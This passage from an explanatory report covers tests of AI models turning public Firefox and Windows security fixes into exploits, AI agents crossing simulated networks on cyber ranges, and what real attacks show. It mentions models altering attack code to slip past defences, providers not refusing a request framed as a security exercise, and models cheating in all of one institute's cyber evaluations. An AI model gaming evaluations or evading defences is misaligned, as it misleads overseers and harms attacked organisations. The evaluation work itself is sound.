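- two copies of the engine, one with the flaw and one with the fix, both with a sanitizer

The researchers did not give the model Mozilla's advisory or the example supplied by whoever reported the flaw. The model worked in a container with a command line and a text editor but no internet access, and each attempt was limited to three million tokens.

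The first task was to write a PoC that crashed the old copy but not the fixed one. Six models each had three attempts per flaw. Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded on two flaws, Opus 4.8 on 11 and Mythos Preview on 14. Mythos Preview produced its first PoC in about 12 minutes, the next 12 within 40 minutes and the last in roughly three hours.

Xiao and colleagues timed each flaw separately and used the fastest successful attempt, so "13 within 40 minutes" applies to an attacker who runs all the attempts in parallel. An attacker with less computing power would have to wait longer.

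The strongest model was also much more consistent. The researchers gave Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8 and Opus 4.6 another 50 attempts at each flaw. Mythos Preview succeeded every time on seven of the 18 flaws, while Opus 4.8 and Opus 4.6 each did so on only one.

The second task was to turn a PoC into an exploit, again with three attempts and three million tokens for each. An exploit counted if it read a random secret from a file that JavaScript can't normally reach and worked only on the copy with the flaw. Mythos Preview exploited eight flaws, Opus 4.8 two, and Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 one each. The other two models exploited none.

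Mythos Preview produced its first exploit in just under an hour, including the time for the PoC, and all eight in roughly 12 hours. Mozilla had put the fix for the first flaw in its public source code 18 days before it released Firefox 148, so an attacker who started on the day of the fix would have had a working exploit for more than 17 days before ordinary users could install the new version. This scenario is hypothetical because the researchers used only fixes that had been public for at least 90 days. Across the 18 patches, the median gap between public fix and release was 19 days.

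But these exploits targeted the engine's standalone shell, a command-line program without the rest of the browser, and would not have taken over anyone's computer. In Firefox itself, a sandbox separates the process that displays a web page from the user's files, so an attacker with one of the eight exploits would still need a way out of the sandbox.

### Twenty-one Windows patches without source code

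Microsoft doesn't publish the source code of Windows, so Xiao and colleagues' second test is closer to the reverse engineering described in the last two sections. They chose 21 flaws in the Windows kernel from January and February 2026, all of which let someone with an ordinary account on a machine take full control of it. The flaws became public after every tested model's training data ended.

The model received what an attacker could have had on the day of the patch: the old and new binaries, Microsoft's public list of function names, Ghidra's pseudocode for the old binary, a list of the functions that differed, and Microsoft's short advisory. Conventional software had therefore already done part of the comparison. The reported times don't include the roughly two hours it took to prepare the pseudocode and the lists of differences for all the files. The function names also helped considerably.

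The agent could try its code on a live copy of Windows Server 2025, logged in as an ordinary user. The researchers set this copy to crash as soon as a memory error occurred, which made such errors easier to see. For grading, they recompiled the agent's code and ran it on a fresh machine. A proof of concept had to crash the machine, and a full exploit had to give the ordinary user the privileges of SYSTEM, the account with full control. A language model then checked that the attack used the assigned flaw and had not tampered with the grading.

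Each model again had three attempts at each flaw:

| Model | Crashed the kernel | Gained full control |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 18 of 21 | 8 of 21 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 15 of 21 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 13 of 21 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 13 of 21 | 0 |

The missing source code seems to have hardly hindered the models at the first stage, where Mythos Preview succeeded on 86% of the Windows flaws and 78% of the Firefox ones, though the flaws and materials differed too much for a proper comparison. Opus 4.8 came close to full control in several attempts. It could read and write memory at chosen addresses and get around the randomized memory layout, but it couldn't combine these abilities into a complete exploit.

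Mythos Preview produced its first crash in 31 minutes and all 18 in less than six hours, at a cost of roughly $2,200, or about $120 each. The eight full exploits cost $15,700, or $1,962.50 each. If that total excludes the initial crashes, the cost per exploit rises to about $2,240. SecurityWeek reports that the model delivered all eight within 18 hours.

All eight exploits would have been ready on the first day, but companies take much longer to install Windows updates. Windows Autopatch, a Microsoft service that manages updates, typically takes seven days to offer a patch to 90% of a company's machines and forces a restart on day 11.

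Xiao and colleagues' results don't support their claim that a lone operator with no specialised expertise can now exploit a month's worth of patches "in a single afternoon". Eight exploits took 12 hours for Firefox and 18 for Windows, and more than half of the patches in each test yielded no exploit. No beginner took part, and experts had built the harness, the test machines and the helper scripts. Exploiting patches clearly takes less expertise than it did, but the study doesn't measure how much is still needed.

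### Flaws that Microsoft rated unlikely to be exploited

Microsoft's advisories rate how likely each flaw is to be exploited, and many offices use these ratings to decide what to patch first. Microsoft had rated 14 of the 21 kernel flaws "Exploitation Less Likely" or "Exploitation Unlikely". Mythos Preview crashed the kernel with 13 of these 14 and with five of the other seven. In this small sample, flaws rated less likely to be exploited were no harder for the model to trigger.

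That comparison is a little unfair to Microsoft, because its ratings cover the likelihood of exploitation, and a crash is only the first step toward an exploit. At least one of the eight full exploits used a flaw rated "Exploitation Unlikely". Xiao and colleagues don't give the ratings for the other seven, so only one case is direct evidence that the ratings fail for exploits.

A rating can also correctly predict that attackers won't use a flaw even when it misjudges how hard the flaw is to exploit. Of roughly 95,000 CVEs assigned in 2026, only around 200 had reached CISA's catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities by mid-November, according to Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026), so a prediction that a given flaw will stay unused is nearly always right. That may change if difficulty was one of the reasons attackers ignored so many flaws and language models reduce it. Xiao and colleagues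 suggest that Microsoft may have to recalibrate its ratings, which reflect what human researchers can do.

Even at these prices, an attacker with a few thousand dollars would, like the office, need to triage flaws before trying to exploit them. Microsoft's November 2026 update fixed nearly 1,100 flaws, more than 500 of which let an attacker gain extra privileges. The Windows test cost about $750 per patch attempted, successful or not. At that rate, trying 500 would cost about $375,000, although many of these flaws aren't in the kernel and might cost more or less to exploit.

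### An open model against the whole browser

Few attackers had access to Mythos Preview in June. In October 2026, *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) reported a test of GLM 5.3 by the research organisation Epoch AI. GLM 5.3 is an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in August. The test's goal was also more ambitious than Anthropic's. The model had to build a web page that read a file from a visitor's computer and sent it to the attacker, without the visitor clicking on anything.

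GLM 5.3 succeeded against all six Firefox versions that were current between 17 September and 26 October, from 156.0 to 158.0.1. It received the browser, some simple tools, the information that was public on each version's release date, and instructions to look for fixes that had not yet reached the released version. KIberblick reports that the model then identified the security fixes and chose which flaws to combine without further help. It had up to 48 hours per attempt, and the fastest success took about 12 hours.

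Each of the six successful attacks cost about $1,000 in computing. Epoch AI spent more than $100,000 on the Firefox research overall, including preliminary tests and building a realistic offline environment. A real attacker could avoid some of the other spending by using the live internet, but the $1,000 figure only covers an attack made once the set-up works.

All the attacks on the newest versions of Firefox needed a zero-day (an unpublished flaw) as well as an n-day (a flaw with a published fix). In one attempt, GLM 5.3 used a published fix to gain control of memory inside the browser, but Firefox's other protections still stopped it from reading the file. The zero-day was needed to get past those protections, and the model found it again in every attempt.

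The "six out of six" result is more impressive than it sounds in one respect, because the model could find a missing part that no patch had revealed. But the six versions were not independent tests, since several attacks relied on the same unpublished flaw. Mozilla fixed that flaw in Firefox 159.0 on 27 October, and Ament and colleagues expect future attacks of this kind to be harder, though they haven't shown that such attacks will fail. OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber later found 81 other flaws in Firefox that Mozilla rated as high severity, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* (2026), although many of these may be useless for escaping the sandbox.

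Similar attempts on Google's Chrome failed after about $100,000 of computing. Ament and colleagues don't treat this as strong evidence that Chrome is safe, since better prompts or a better model might succeed. A smaller test by Anthropic gives some support to their caution. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that researchers gave GLM-5.3-Flash, a smaller version of GLM-5.3, public information about a recent Chrome flaw and another known flaw. The model combined the two into an exploit after eight hours of work and 20 minutes of human attention, for $20.40. The researchers had chosen the flaws for it, so the obstacle in Epoch AI's Chrome attempts may have been finding a suitable pair.

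No company that offers GLM 5.3 as a service, including Z.ai, refused or blocked any of Epoch AI's requests. Epoch AI had described the task as a security exercise, but a criminal could do the same. Better filters would not solve the problem, since people can run open-weight models without them.

### How the tests differ

| | Anthropic, Firefox | Anthropic, Windows | Epoch AI, Firefox |
|---|---|---|---|
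| Target | JavaScript engine on its own | Kernel of Windows Server 2025 | Whole browser |
| Who picks the patch | The researchers | The researchers | The model |
| Form of the fix | Changed source code | Old and new binaries | Changed source code |
| Flaws used | The assigned one | The assigned one | Several, including an unpublished one on the newest versions |
| Limit per attempt | Three million tokens | Not stated | 48 hours |
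| Successes | 8 of 18 patches | 8 of 21 patches | 6 of 6 releases |
| Cost per success | Not stated | About $2,000 | About $1,000, after set-up |
| Access to the model | Restricted | Restricted | Anyone can download it |

The success rates from the two tests are not comparable. Anthropic's models had to exploit the flaw they were given, which may not have been exploitable, while GLM 5.3, in Epoch AI's test, could look through every recent fix and needed only one good starting point per release. An attacker can also choose among fixes, so Epoch AI's test is closer to a real attack in this respect. Anthropic's test is better for estimating what share of patches a model can exploit.

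Epoch AI's test is also the only one of the three that covers all of patch comparison. In the Firefox test, Anthropic's researchers had already picked out the security fixes, and in the Windows test, the model had an advisory describing the kind of mistake to look for.

The difference between the models themselves may be small. In Anthropic's tests on ExploitBench, according to Kumari, GLM 5.3 produced complete exploits in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview. If the models also perform similarly on patches, restricting Mythos Preview delayed public access to this ability by only a few months. However, Epoch AI did not test an open model on Windows.

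Developers' newest models are probably well beyond both. Clubic's *OpenAI lance GPT-6 Cyber pour traquer les failles et tester leur exploitation* reports that GPT-6 Cyber wrote working exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, against 166 for OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol with the same research tool. Of those 948 flaws, 588 were previously unknown and the other 360 were already known. These are OpenAI's own figures, and they don't show how much the model relied on published fixes.

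### Was the exploit the scarce part?

Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker must also find vulnerable machines, deliver the exploit and avoid detection. They argue that writing the exploit was the step most limited by a shortage of experts, so making it easy matters even if the other steps stay the same.

How much cheaper exploits help an attacker depends on the target. Firefox has about 200 million users, and an attacker can reach them through any web page they can be persuaded to visit. A working exploit against the current version would have been the hardest thing to get, and Epoch AI's result suggests that it now costs about as much as a laptop. The Windows exploits work only for someone who already has an account on the machine, so an attacker targeting the office that runs Tern would need another way in first. Cheaper exploits would help with only one step of that attack,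 and it may not have been the step that was stopping them.

Another weakness is that Anthropic tested its own models, which it has a commercial interest in showing to be capable. Nobody outside the company has repeated the Windows test. However, most of the grading was mechanical, which left little room for generous judgement. Epoch AI's success with another company's model also makes the Firefox findings more believable, although it used a different test.

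### Shortening the gap

The obvious defence is to release fixes sooner. Firefox and Chrome now ship updates every week. That is a large improvement on 19 days, but still long enough to build an attack, since GLM 5.3 needed less than 48 hours for each of its attacks. Software makers can't eliminate the delay, because an untested fix may not work or may break something else.

Software makers can also reveal less. Antipov (2026), in *Патч Firefox теперь подсказывает хакерам, как ломать старые версии*, reports that Mozilla has gone back to keeping regression tests secret until users have the fix. Mozilla also plans to release fixes for the process that displays web pages and fixes for the sandbox around it at different times, so that users are less often missing both after they become public. An attacker who learned of one flaw from a patch would then have to find the other without a patch as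 a guide. Mozilla has not announced when it will start staggering fixes, and GLM 5.3 has already shown that a model can sometimes find the other flaw.

Ament and colleagues recommend keeping fixes private until release, where possible. This works only if nobody else finds the flaw before then, which is becoming less likely. The team behind OpenSSH, a widely used program for logging in to remote machines, has several times seen AI tools identify a security bug that another researcher later found independently. According to Hackaday, the team now plans to release fixes more often instead of saving them up.

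Since February 2026, when Mozilla began using advanced models to look for bugs, it has shipped more than seven times as many security fixes as in the same period of 2025. These fixes remove flaws that attackers might have found themselves, but until users update, attackers could also use any of the fixes to develop an exploit. Antipov reports that Mozilla has seen signs that GLM 5.3 can exploit some flaws that only stronger models had been able to find.

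Browsers are among the easiest programs to update because they download new versions in the background and need only a restart. Updates for routers and phones often take weeks or months to arrive. Factory control systems and medical devices may have to wait for a scheduled maintenance period, so an exploit that takes two days to build could remain useful against them for years.

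## What a multi-stage campaign requires beyond these tasks

Exploiting Tern is only one of many steps an attacker would take to get the office's payroll records. CyberGym, ExploitBench and the patch studies cover almost none of the others.

### What comes before and after the exploit

A campaign against the office adds at least six kinds of work:

- Choosing a target: the attacker must decide which of many thousands of organisations is worth the trouble, and find out what software it runs.
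- First access: the attacker needs one way in, and an exploit is often not the easiest. UK ministers wrote to businesses in April 2026 that most successful attacks still use simple weaknesses such as outdated software and weak passwords, according to Eastern Eye's *3 steps businesses must take to avoid AI cyberattacks*.
- Moving between machines: the preview server probably holds no payroll records, so the attacker must find out which other machines it can reach and what is needed to get into them, then do the same again from each new machine. *Incalmo* (2025), a study by Singer and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University, gives the 2017 breach of the credit agency Equifax as an example of an attack across several machines.
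- Remembering what was learned: a password found in the first hour may open a server that the attacker discovers in the ninth.
- Recovering from errors: in a container, a failed attempt costs only time and money. On a live server it may crash Tern, and the staff will want to know why previews have stopped.
- Avoiding defenders: people and software watch for odd logins and large transfers. If they notice something, they may disconnect a server or change a password, and some of what the attacker has learned stops being true.

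The last three are needed throughout the campaign, which makes them hard to test separately. Memory is an example. The best agents in Doria and colleagues' study needed no notes for a small program, but an attack lasting many hours across 20 machines produces far too much output for a context window. The agent or its harness therefore has to select what to keep.

### How self-contained each test is

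The five questions from the first section separate a cyber range from the other tests:

| Task | Target supplied | Flaw supplied | One program only | Checked at once | Resistance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE rating | Yes | Yes, as a description | Yes | Yes, against the published score | No |
| Crash (CyberGym) | Yes | Yes, usually as a description | Yes | Yes, by a sanitizer | No |
| Exploit (ExploitBench) | Yes | Yes, with its patch | Yes | Yes, automatically | Mitigations, no defender |
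| Binary analysis (CREBench) | Yes | None involved | Yes | Yes, by a script | Mild obfuscation in a third of the puzzles |
| Patch study (Windows kernel) | Yes | Yes, within the patch | Yes | Yes, on a fresh machine | Mitigations, no defender |
| Cyber range | The network, but not the route through it | No | No | Yes, when the agent reaches the goal | Sometimes automatic, seldom human |

A cyber range adds most in the middle two columns. The agent has to find weaknesses on several machines without being told where they are, and use what it gets from one machine to attack the next. But the researchers still choose the target organisation, and the agent usually starts with a connection to its network.

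Feedback is also clearer in a cyber range than in a real attack. A range has a defined goal, and a script can detect when the agent has reached it. An attacker who has copied 10,000 files from an office may need days to find out whether the payroll records are among them.

### Thirty-two steps in a row

A simple estimate of how much harder a campaign is than its individual steps assumes that all n steps must succeed and that each succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. The campaign then succeeds with probability pⁿ.

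The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, built a range called The Last Ones that has 32 steps. With n = 32, the formula gives:

| Success at each step | Success at all 32 |
|---|---|
| 90% | 3% |
| 95% | 19% |
| 98% | 52% |
| 99% | 72% |

A model that gets nine steps out of ten right would look excellent on most single-task benchmarks, but it would finish this campaign only about once in 30 tries. Raising the success rate per step from 95% to 99% is a modest gain on a benchmark, but the table shows that it nearly quadruples the share of campaigns that succeed.

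Retries make a large difference. If an agent can attempt a step r times, and the attempts are independent, its chance of getting past that step rises from p to 1 − (1 − p)^r. For a fairly unreliable agent that succeeds at 80% of first attempts:

| Attempts allowed per step | Success at each step | Success at all 32 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 0.1% |
| 2 | 96% | 27% |
| 3 | 99.2% | 77% |
| 4 | 99.84% | 95% |

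An agent that makes frequent mistakes can still complete a long chain of steps if it notices them and nobody stops it from retrying.

Retries help less when a defender is present. Suppose the agent has up to three attempts per step, and each failed attempt carries a 10% chance that the defender notices and shuts the attack down. The chance of completing one step is then 0.8 + (0.2 × 0.9 × 0.8) + (0.2 × 0.9)² × 0.8 = 0.970, and the chance of completing all 32 is 38%, down from 77%. A real defender may also notice successful steps, which would lower the agent's chances further.

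Alias Robotics' *The Unfair Advantage in Cyber Defense* reports that attackers' success rate fell to between 0% and 55% once an automated defender could close ports and change rules during the attack. Alias Robotics is promoting its own defender, so someone else should repeat the experiment before anyone relies on those numbers.

### Where the simple model goes wrong

The steps in a real campaign vary in difficulty. Suppose 31 steps succeed 99.9% of the time and one succeeds 10% of the time. The average is about 97%, and the formula gives a 39% chance of finishing. The true chance is just under 10%, because the hard step causes almost all the failures. An average score over many tasks can therefore be very misleading about a chain that contains one task the model can't do.

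The steps also depend on each other, sometimes in the attacker's favour. An agent that misunderstands how a network is organised may fail at many steps, while one that understands it passes them all. In the 98% case, if all the failures fall in the same 2% of runs, the campaign succeeds 98% of the time instead of 52%. Dependence can also work against the attacker, for example if an early mistake crashes the only server that connects to the rest of the network.

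The formula's other big omission is alternative routes. It assumes that every step is necessary, but an attacker who can't get from the preview server to the payroll server might get there through a printer or a manager's laptop. With three independent routes that each work 20% of the time, at least one works 49% of the time. Large, untidy networks probably have more of these routes than a range whose builders planted a single path.

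The formula helps explain why chains are hard and why progress on them can look sudden. It can't turn a benchmark score into a forecast, because nobody knows the value of p for each step, how the steps depend on each other or how many routes there are.

### Testing the stages separately

Testing the stages of a chain one at a time can show where it breaks. *AgentCyberRange* (2026), from the Nuwa Frontier AI Safety Lab, does this on open ranges that other researchers can run. Some tasks involve breaking into real web applications. Others take place in networks that resemble a company's and cover post-exploitation, which is what an attacker does after getting into a first machine. A toolchain sets up the ranges, records what the agent does and checks its claims against evidence.

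The models completed what the researchers call a "non-trivial fraction" of the tasks at both stages. They also found vulnerabilities that the researchers had not included in the benchmark, much as agents in CyberGym found new flaws while looking for old ones. In some cases they changed their attack code until the target machine's defences no longer blocked it. No test in the earlier sections measured this kind of defender avoidance, although the defender here was a program, not a person.

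An agent that can complete each stage separately may still fail to complete them in sequence. For example, an agent that completes half of the web tasks and half of the post-exploitation tasks would complete both in a quarter of its attempts if the outcomes were independent. It would also have to carry over what it learned in the first stage. Showing that a model can combine the necessary skills therefore requires a continuous run, although testing the stages separately can reveal that it lacks one of them.

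### A software layer between the model and the network

Singer and colleagues built MHBench, a set of 40 simulated networks, and used it to test language models on whole attacks. Leading models using the best existing methods were largely unable to complete an attack across several machines.

The researchers then added a layer of software, Incalmo, between the model and the network. Without it, a model has to plan the attack and get every command right. With Incalmo, the model plans larger tasks and hands each one to a specialised agent that can carry it out. In the office that runs Tern, the model might choose finding a way from the preview server to the payroll server as the next task, and the specialised agent would handle the details.

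With the layer in place, successful attacks took between 12 and 54 minutes and cost at most $15 in model fees. Even Claude Haiku 3.5, a small and cheap model, succeeded in most of the environments, and *Incalmo* concludes that the layer mattered more than model size.

Going by the pⁿ formula, this is probably because the model has fewer chances to go wrong, even though it is no better at any single step. If 32 small steps become eight larger decisions, and the software carries them out reliably, a model that is right 95% of the time at each step finishes 66% of attacks instead of 19%.

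This makes it harder to say what a model can do "by itself". A bare model's failure on a range may be poor evidence of what it could do for someone who has built such a layer. But the layer contains its makers' knowledge of how network attacks work, so part of the success is theirs rather than Haiku's. A criminal without that knowledge would have to obtain the layer from someone else. The same researchers also designed both the layer and the networks, and the layer may suit the kinds of network they had in mind.

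Singer and colleagues tested models from 2025 and earlier. A year later, some models could complete a range without a layer of this kind.

### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

The Last Ones simulates an attack on a company's network. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, its 32 steps span four subnets (separate sections of the network) and about 20 machines, and a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete them. The experts who built it arranged the weaknesses in sequence, so that solving one part opens the next. The attack starts after the intruder has gained initial access. No defenders are active, and an agent is not penalized for setting off an alert.

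In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the range, succeeding in three of ten runs. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that GPT-5.5 became the second, succeeding in two of ten, and that a later version of Mythos Preview succeeded in six of ten.

Under the simple formula, completing three runs in ten corresponds to a success rate of 96.3% at each step, and completing six in ten to 98.4%. An improvement of two percentage points per step would therefore double the share of completed runs. With only ten runs each, the difference between three and six could also easily be chance (p = 0.37).

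Cooling Tower, a second AISI range, simulates an attack on an industrial control system. GPT-5.5 did not complete it, and no other model had done so by then. A single unusual step might have stopped every model, as in the example with 31 easy steps and one hard one, so results from this one range can't show that industrial systems are safer than office systems.

The average number of steps completed is more informative than a pass or fail. GLM-5.2, the predecessor of the open model that exploited Firefox, kept pace with Claude Opus 4.6 as far as step 11 and then stalled. It had reached step 7 with slightly fewer tokens, on average, than any other model. AISI points out that these results don't show whether a model stalled because it lacked a particular security skill or because it couldn't sustain a long plan. The difference matters for predicting how the next model will do, since one better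 tool might make up for a missing skill.

Cost was not a major obstacle, even on these long runs. A run of 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. A model that succeeds in three runs out of ten has an 83% chance of at least one success in five independent runs. This calculation applies to a range, which researchers can reset after each failure, but not to an office network, where detecting one intruder changes the conditions for the next attempt.

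### The task-length trend

AISI also measures progress by the length of the tasks that models can complete alone, using narrow tasks that each test a specific skill such as exploitation or reverse engineering. It reports that this length has been doubling every few months, that the doubling has sped up, and that recent models exceeded the earlier trend. The ministers' letter of April 2026 put the doubling time at roughly four months, down from eight, which raises the yearly increase from nearly threefold to about eightfold.

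These figures describe narrow tasks, so they do not measure how fast models are improving at whole campaigns. A 20-hour task can be one extremely hard problem or 32 moderate ones in a row, and a model might improve at the first kind of task without improving as much at the second kind.

The measured trend also depends on how much compute the testers allow. AISI found that raising the limits changes how capable agents appear, how difficult a task they can solve, and how fast frontier models seem to improve. Mythos Preview's longer runs in ExploitGym were consistent with this.

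### Zero Energy

AISI spent five months building its next range, Zero Energy, and expected that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) reports that the two OpenAI models solved it the first time AISI used the range.

Zero Energy simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. The American security company SpecterOps helped build it, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre helped review its security. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* describes three separately managed groups of Windows accounts and machines, one each for the company's offices, administrators and researchers. The protections include a dedicated workstation for administrators,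 signed or encrypted internal traffic, and software that monitors each machine for attacks.

Unlike The Last Ones, Zero Energy has no planted route. The builders tried to secure the network and did not know of a way through it. A model started on a machine with standard security tools and a connection to the network, but no login for the company's systems. Its only instruction was to obtain the stored, scrambled form of the password belonging to the research group's main administrator.

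| Model | Completed runs that reached the goal | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

The times and costs are from AISI's technical report, as reported by Help Net Security. Mathur writes in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that an unrelated infrastructure problem cut short GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run.

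GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The figure of about five hours in some headlines comes from this run. The median run took almost three times as long and is the better guide to the model's normal performance. The fastest run matters more to someone who can start a dozen runs at once and needs only one to succeed.

Twelve successes in twelve runs is striking compared with three and six out of ten on an easier range. But twelve runs are consistent with a true success rate as low as about 74% (the lower end of a 95% confidence interval), so further runs might not all succeed.

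The models also behaved in ways that AISI had not seen on its earlier ranges. They formed hypotheses about the protected services, designed experiments to test them, combined what they learned on different systems, and built or repaired their own tools. The work drew on cryptography, operating system internals, and network protocol analysis. Much of it resembles the single tasks in CREBench or the Windows patch study, except that nobody had told the models which tasks were needed.

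### How far the Zero Energy result reaches

AISI had turned off the models' safeguards against cyberattacks, so the result does not show what an ordinary customer could do with them. Those safeguards may not offer protection for long, because anyone can run open models without a company's filters, and AISI found that open models trail the best closed ones by four to seven months. Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, expects open models with abilities like Astra's to appear during 2027.

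The most important limitation is that no human or AI responded to intrusions on the range. Its machines had automatic protection, but there was no security team. The median run lasted 15.4 hours, which would have given a staffed security centre two working shifts to notice the intrusion. Haigh said the results give no evidence that a model could evade a capable security team, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*.

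A configuration error also helped the models. The network's router accepted connections that falsely appeared to come from inside, so the models could reach protected internal services without first breaking into the outward-facing machines. AISI describes this as starting from a position of "assumed compromise". Security testers often choose that position on purpose, to plan for an intruder who has already got in. However, the result therefore covers movement within a network and provides very little evidence about first access. AISI plans a version with one starting point outside the network and one inside.

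Other features made the network easier to attack than a carefully run company's might be. AISI had to switch off a Windows protection for stored credentials because it didn't work well inside the simulation, and the machines lacked patches from September 2026 onwards. The network was also small and ran entirely on the company's own premises, whereas most organisations now use cloud services for at least their logins.

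In some respects, a real office network is easier to attack than Zero Energy's simulated one, which had no real users to make mistakes and no forgotten old machines, both of which give attackers extra routes. The NCSC thinks the simulated network may be more secure than many live ones. Help Net Security reports that Haigh, judging by the security practices the NCSC usually finds, considers it possible, even "perhaps likely", that the newest models would compromise some British companies' networks without human help. He also warned against treating the test as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation.

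The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack ‘hardest’ British cybersecurity test* reports that AISI calls its findings "a floor, not a ceiling" for the two models. A better harness, a larger budget or a person guiding the agent might all have improved the results. The findings are therefore a floor for the models' ability on the range, but not necessarily for their success against a real company, because a security team could reduce that success by more than a better harness would increase it. Nobody has measured either effect on Zero Energy.

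### Do single-task scores predict range results?

Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 exploited the most flaws in ExploitGym and were also the first two models to complete The Last Ones, which suggests that the ability to exploit single flaws and the ability to carry out a whole campaign improve together. A plausible common cause is general improvement in programming and in working independently, which should help with both. AISI sees cyber ability as increasingly a by-product of those improvements, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*.

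The pⁿ formula also helps explain how two models with similar single-task scores could have very different completion rates on a long cyber range. The single-task scores would still be informative about each step, but small differences between them would compound over many steps, making completion rates too hard to estimate from a benchmark table.

AISI has run both kinds of test on the same models, which allows a more direct comparison. Its narrow suite for this purpose contains 70 tasks at four levels of difficulty, from 18 that suit a technical person with little security experience to eight that normally require an expert with more than ten years'. Each model had five attempts at each task and up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt, a fortieth of the limit for a run on The Last Ones. The two open models came out differently on the two tests:

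| Model | Comparable model on narrow tasks | Result on The Last Ones |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | About as far as Claude Opus 4.5 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 | Not as far as Claude Sonnet 4.5 |

Both did worse on the range than their scores on narrow tasks suggest. DeepSeek V4-Pro is the clearer case, because it matched Opus 4.5 on single tasks but fell behind a weaker Claude model on the range. AISI treats its range comparisons as weaker evidence than the narrow suite because it has few ranges and many tasks. However, it found broadly the same pattern on its other ranges.

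The two leading models of April 2026 differed widely in browser exploitation but performed similarly on a cyber range. In ExploitBench's main test, Mythos Preview achieved code execution on 18 V8 flaws and GPT-5.5 on none. On the range, The Last Ones, Mythos Preview finished three of ten runs and GPT-5.5 finished two. The gap was smaller there, presumably because breaking out of a JavaScript sandbox is not what limits a model in a weakly defended office network.

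GPT-5.6 Sol also makes it harder to argue that exploit counts predict range results. By OpenAI's figures, it wrote working exploits for 166 Linux kernel flaws, which would have been extraordinary a year earlier, but it never solved Zero Energy. Attacking a Windows network takes other skills, so a count of Linux exploits may have been the wrong measure to use.

AISI's own forecast is perhaps the best evidence that performance on multi-stage campaigns is hard to predict from narrow-task results. The institute had years of those results and knew that the trend was accelerating, yet it expected that no model released in 2026 would solve Zero Energy. That forecast was far off, and an outsider with a benchmark table is unlikely to do better than the people with the most data on both kinds of test.

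Shortcuts make both kinds of score less reliable. AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found models cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. An agent that reaches a goal by exploiting a mistake in the test may get credit for a skill it doesn't have, and this could happen more on one kind of test than on the other.

Single-task scores seem good enough to rank models roughly and to rule out those that fail at the basic steps. They poorly predict whether a strong model will finish a particular range, and Singer and colleagues' results suggest that the harness can matter more than the model. Researchers could get a better answer with a fairly simple experiment. They would save the state of a range before each step, test a model on every step separately, and compare the product of its success rates with its completion rate on full runs. If the completion rate were much lower than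 the product, the difference would directly measure how much the model loses by having to remember, plan and recover over a long attack.

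## What has been observed in real attacks

In the laboratory, models have turned patches into exploits within hours and crossed simulated networks without help. Criminals and spies can use many of the same models, so if the laboratory results carry over, records of real attacks should contain signs of it. Those records have large gaps, because attackers hide their work and many victims never notice the attack.

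### What would count as evidence

| Evidence | What it would suggest | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers exploit flaws sooner after disclosure | Exploits take less work to write | Who or what wrote the exploit, and earlier attacks that nobody noticed |
| Attackers exploit more flaws | Attackers can produce more exploits | Whether there were simply more flaws to choose from, or more people looking for attacks |
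| Investigators recover an attacker's tools | Attackers have built what researchers built | Operators who secure their servers, and how often the tools work |
| A company traces a campaign to its model | A model carried out particular steps of a real attack | Models that attackers run on their own computers |

Counts of exploited flaws depend heavily on the source. VulnCheck, a company that sells data on exploited flaws, puts real vulnerable machines online and watches who attacks them. Garrity (2026) reports in *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* that attackers used 61 different flaws against these machines in the first half of 2026, only 12 of which were in CISA's catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities.

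Published exploits are easier to count, but many of them don't work. VulnCheck (2026) tracked more than 14,400 exploits for flaws disclosed in 2025 and linked much of the growth to AI-generated code, some of it broken or misleading. In October 2026, hundreds of non-working proofs of concept appeared after the makers of PHP, a programming language for websites, fixed two flaws. People had to check each one, according to Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026). A surge in exploit code can therefore be evidence that many people are using language models, but it doesn't show that attackers have become more capable.

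Tracing a campaign to a model is harder when the attacker uses someone else's account. Help Net Security describes underground shops that resell stolen access to models, and break-ins that cost some victims more than $100,000 in model fees in one day. An attacker with stolen access also has little reason to care whether an exploit costs $100 or $2,000 to produce.

### Google's counts to August 2026

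Google Threat Intelligence Group, the company's team that tracks attackers, examined disclosures and attacks from January 2025 to August 2026. Monthly CVE disclosures rose from 5,045 in January 2026 to 10,740 in August, according to Help Net Security's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026). Google saw attackers exploit 0.23% of the flaws disclosed during those eight months, or about one in 431. The monthly rates for all exploited flaws in this table follow from the totals:

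| | 2025 | January to August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
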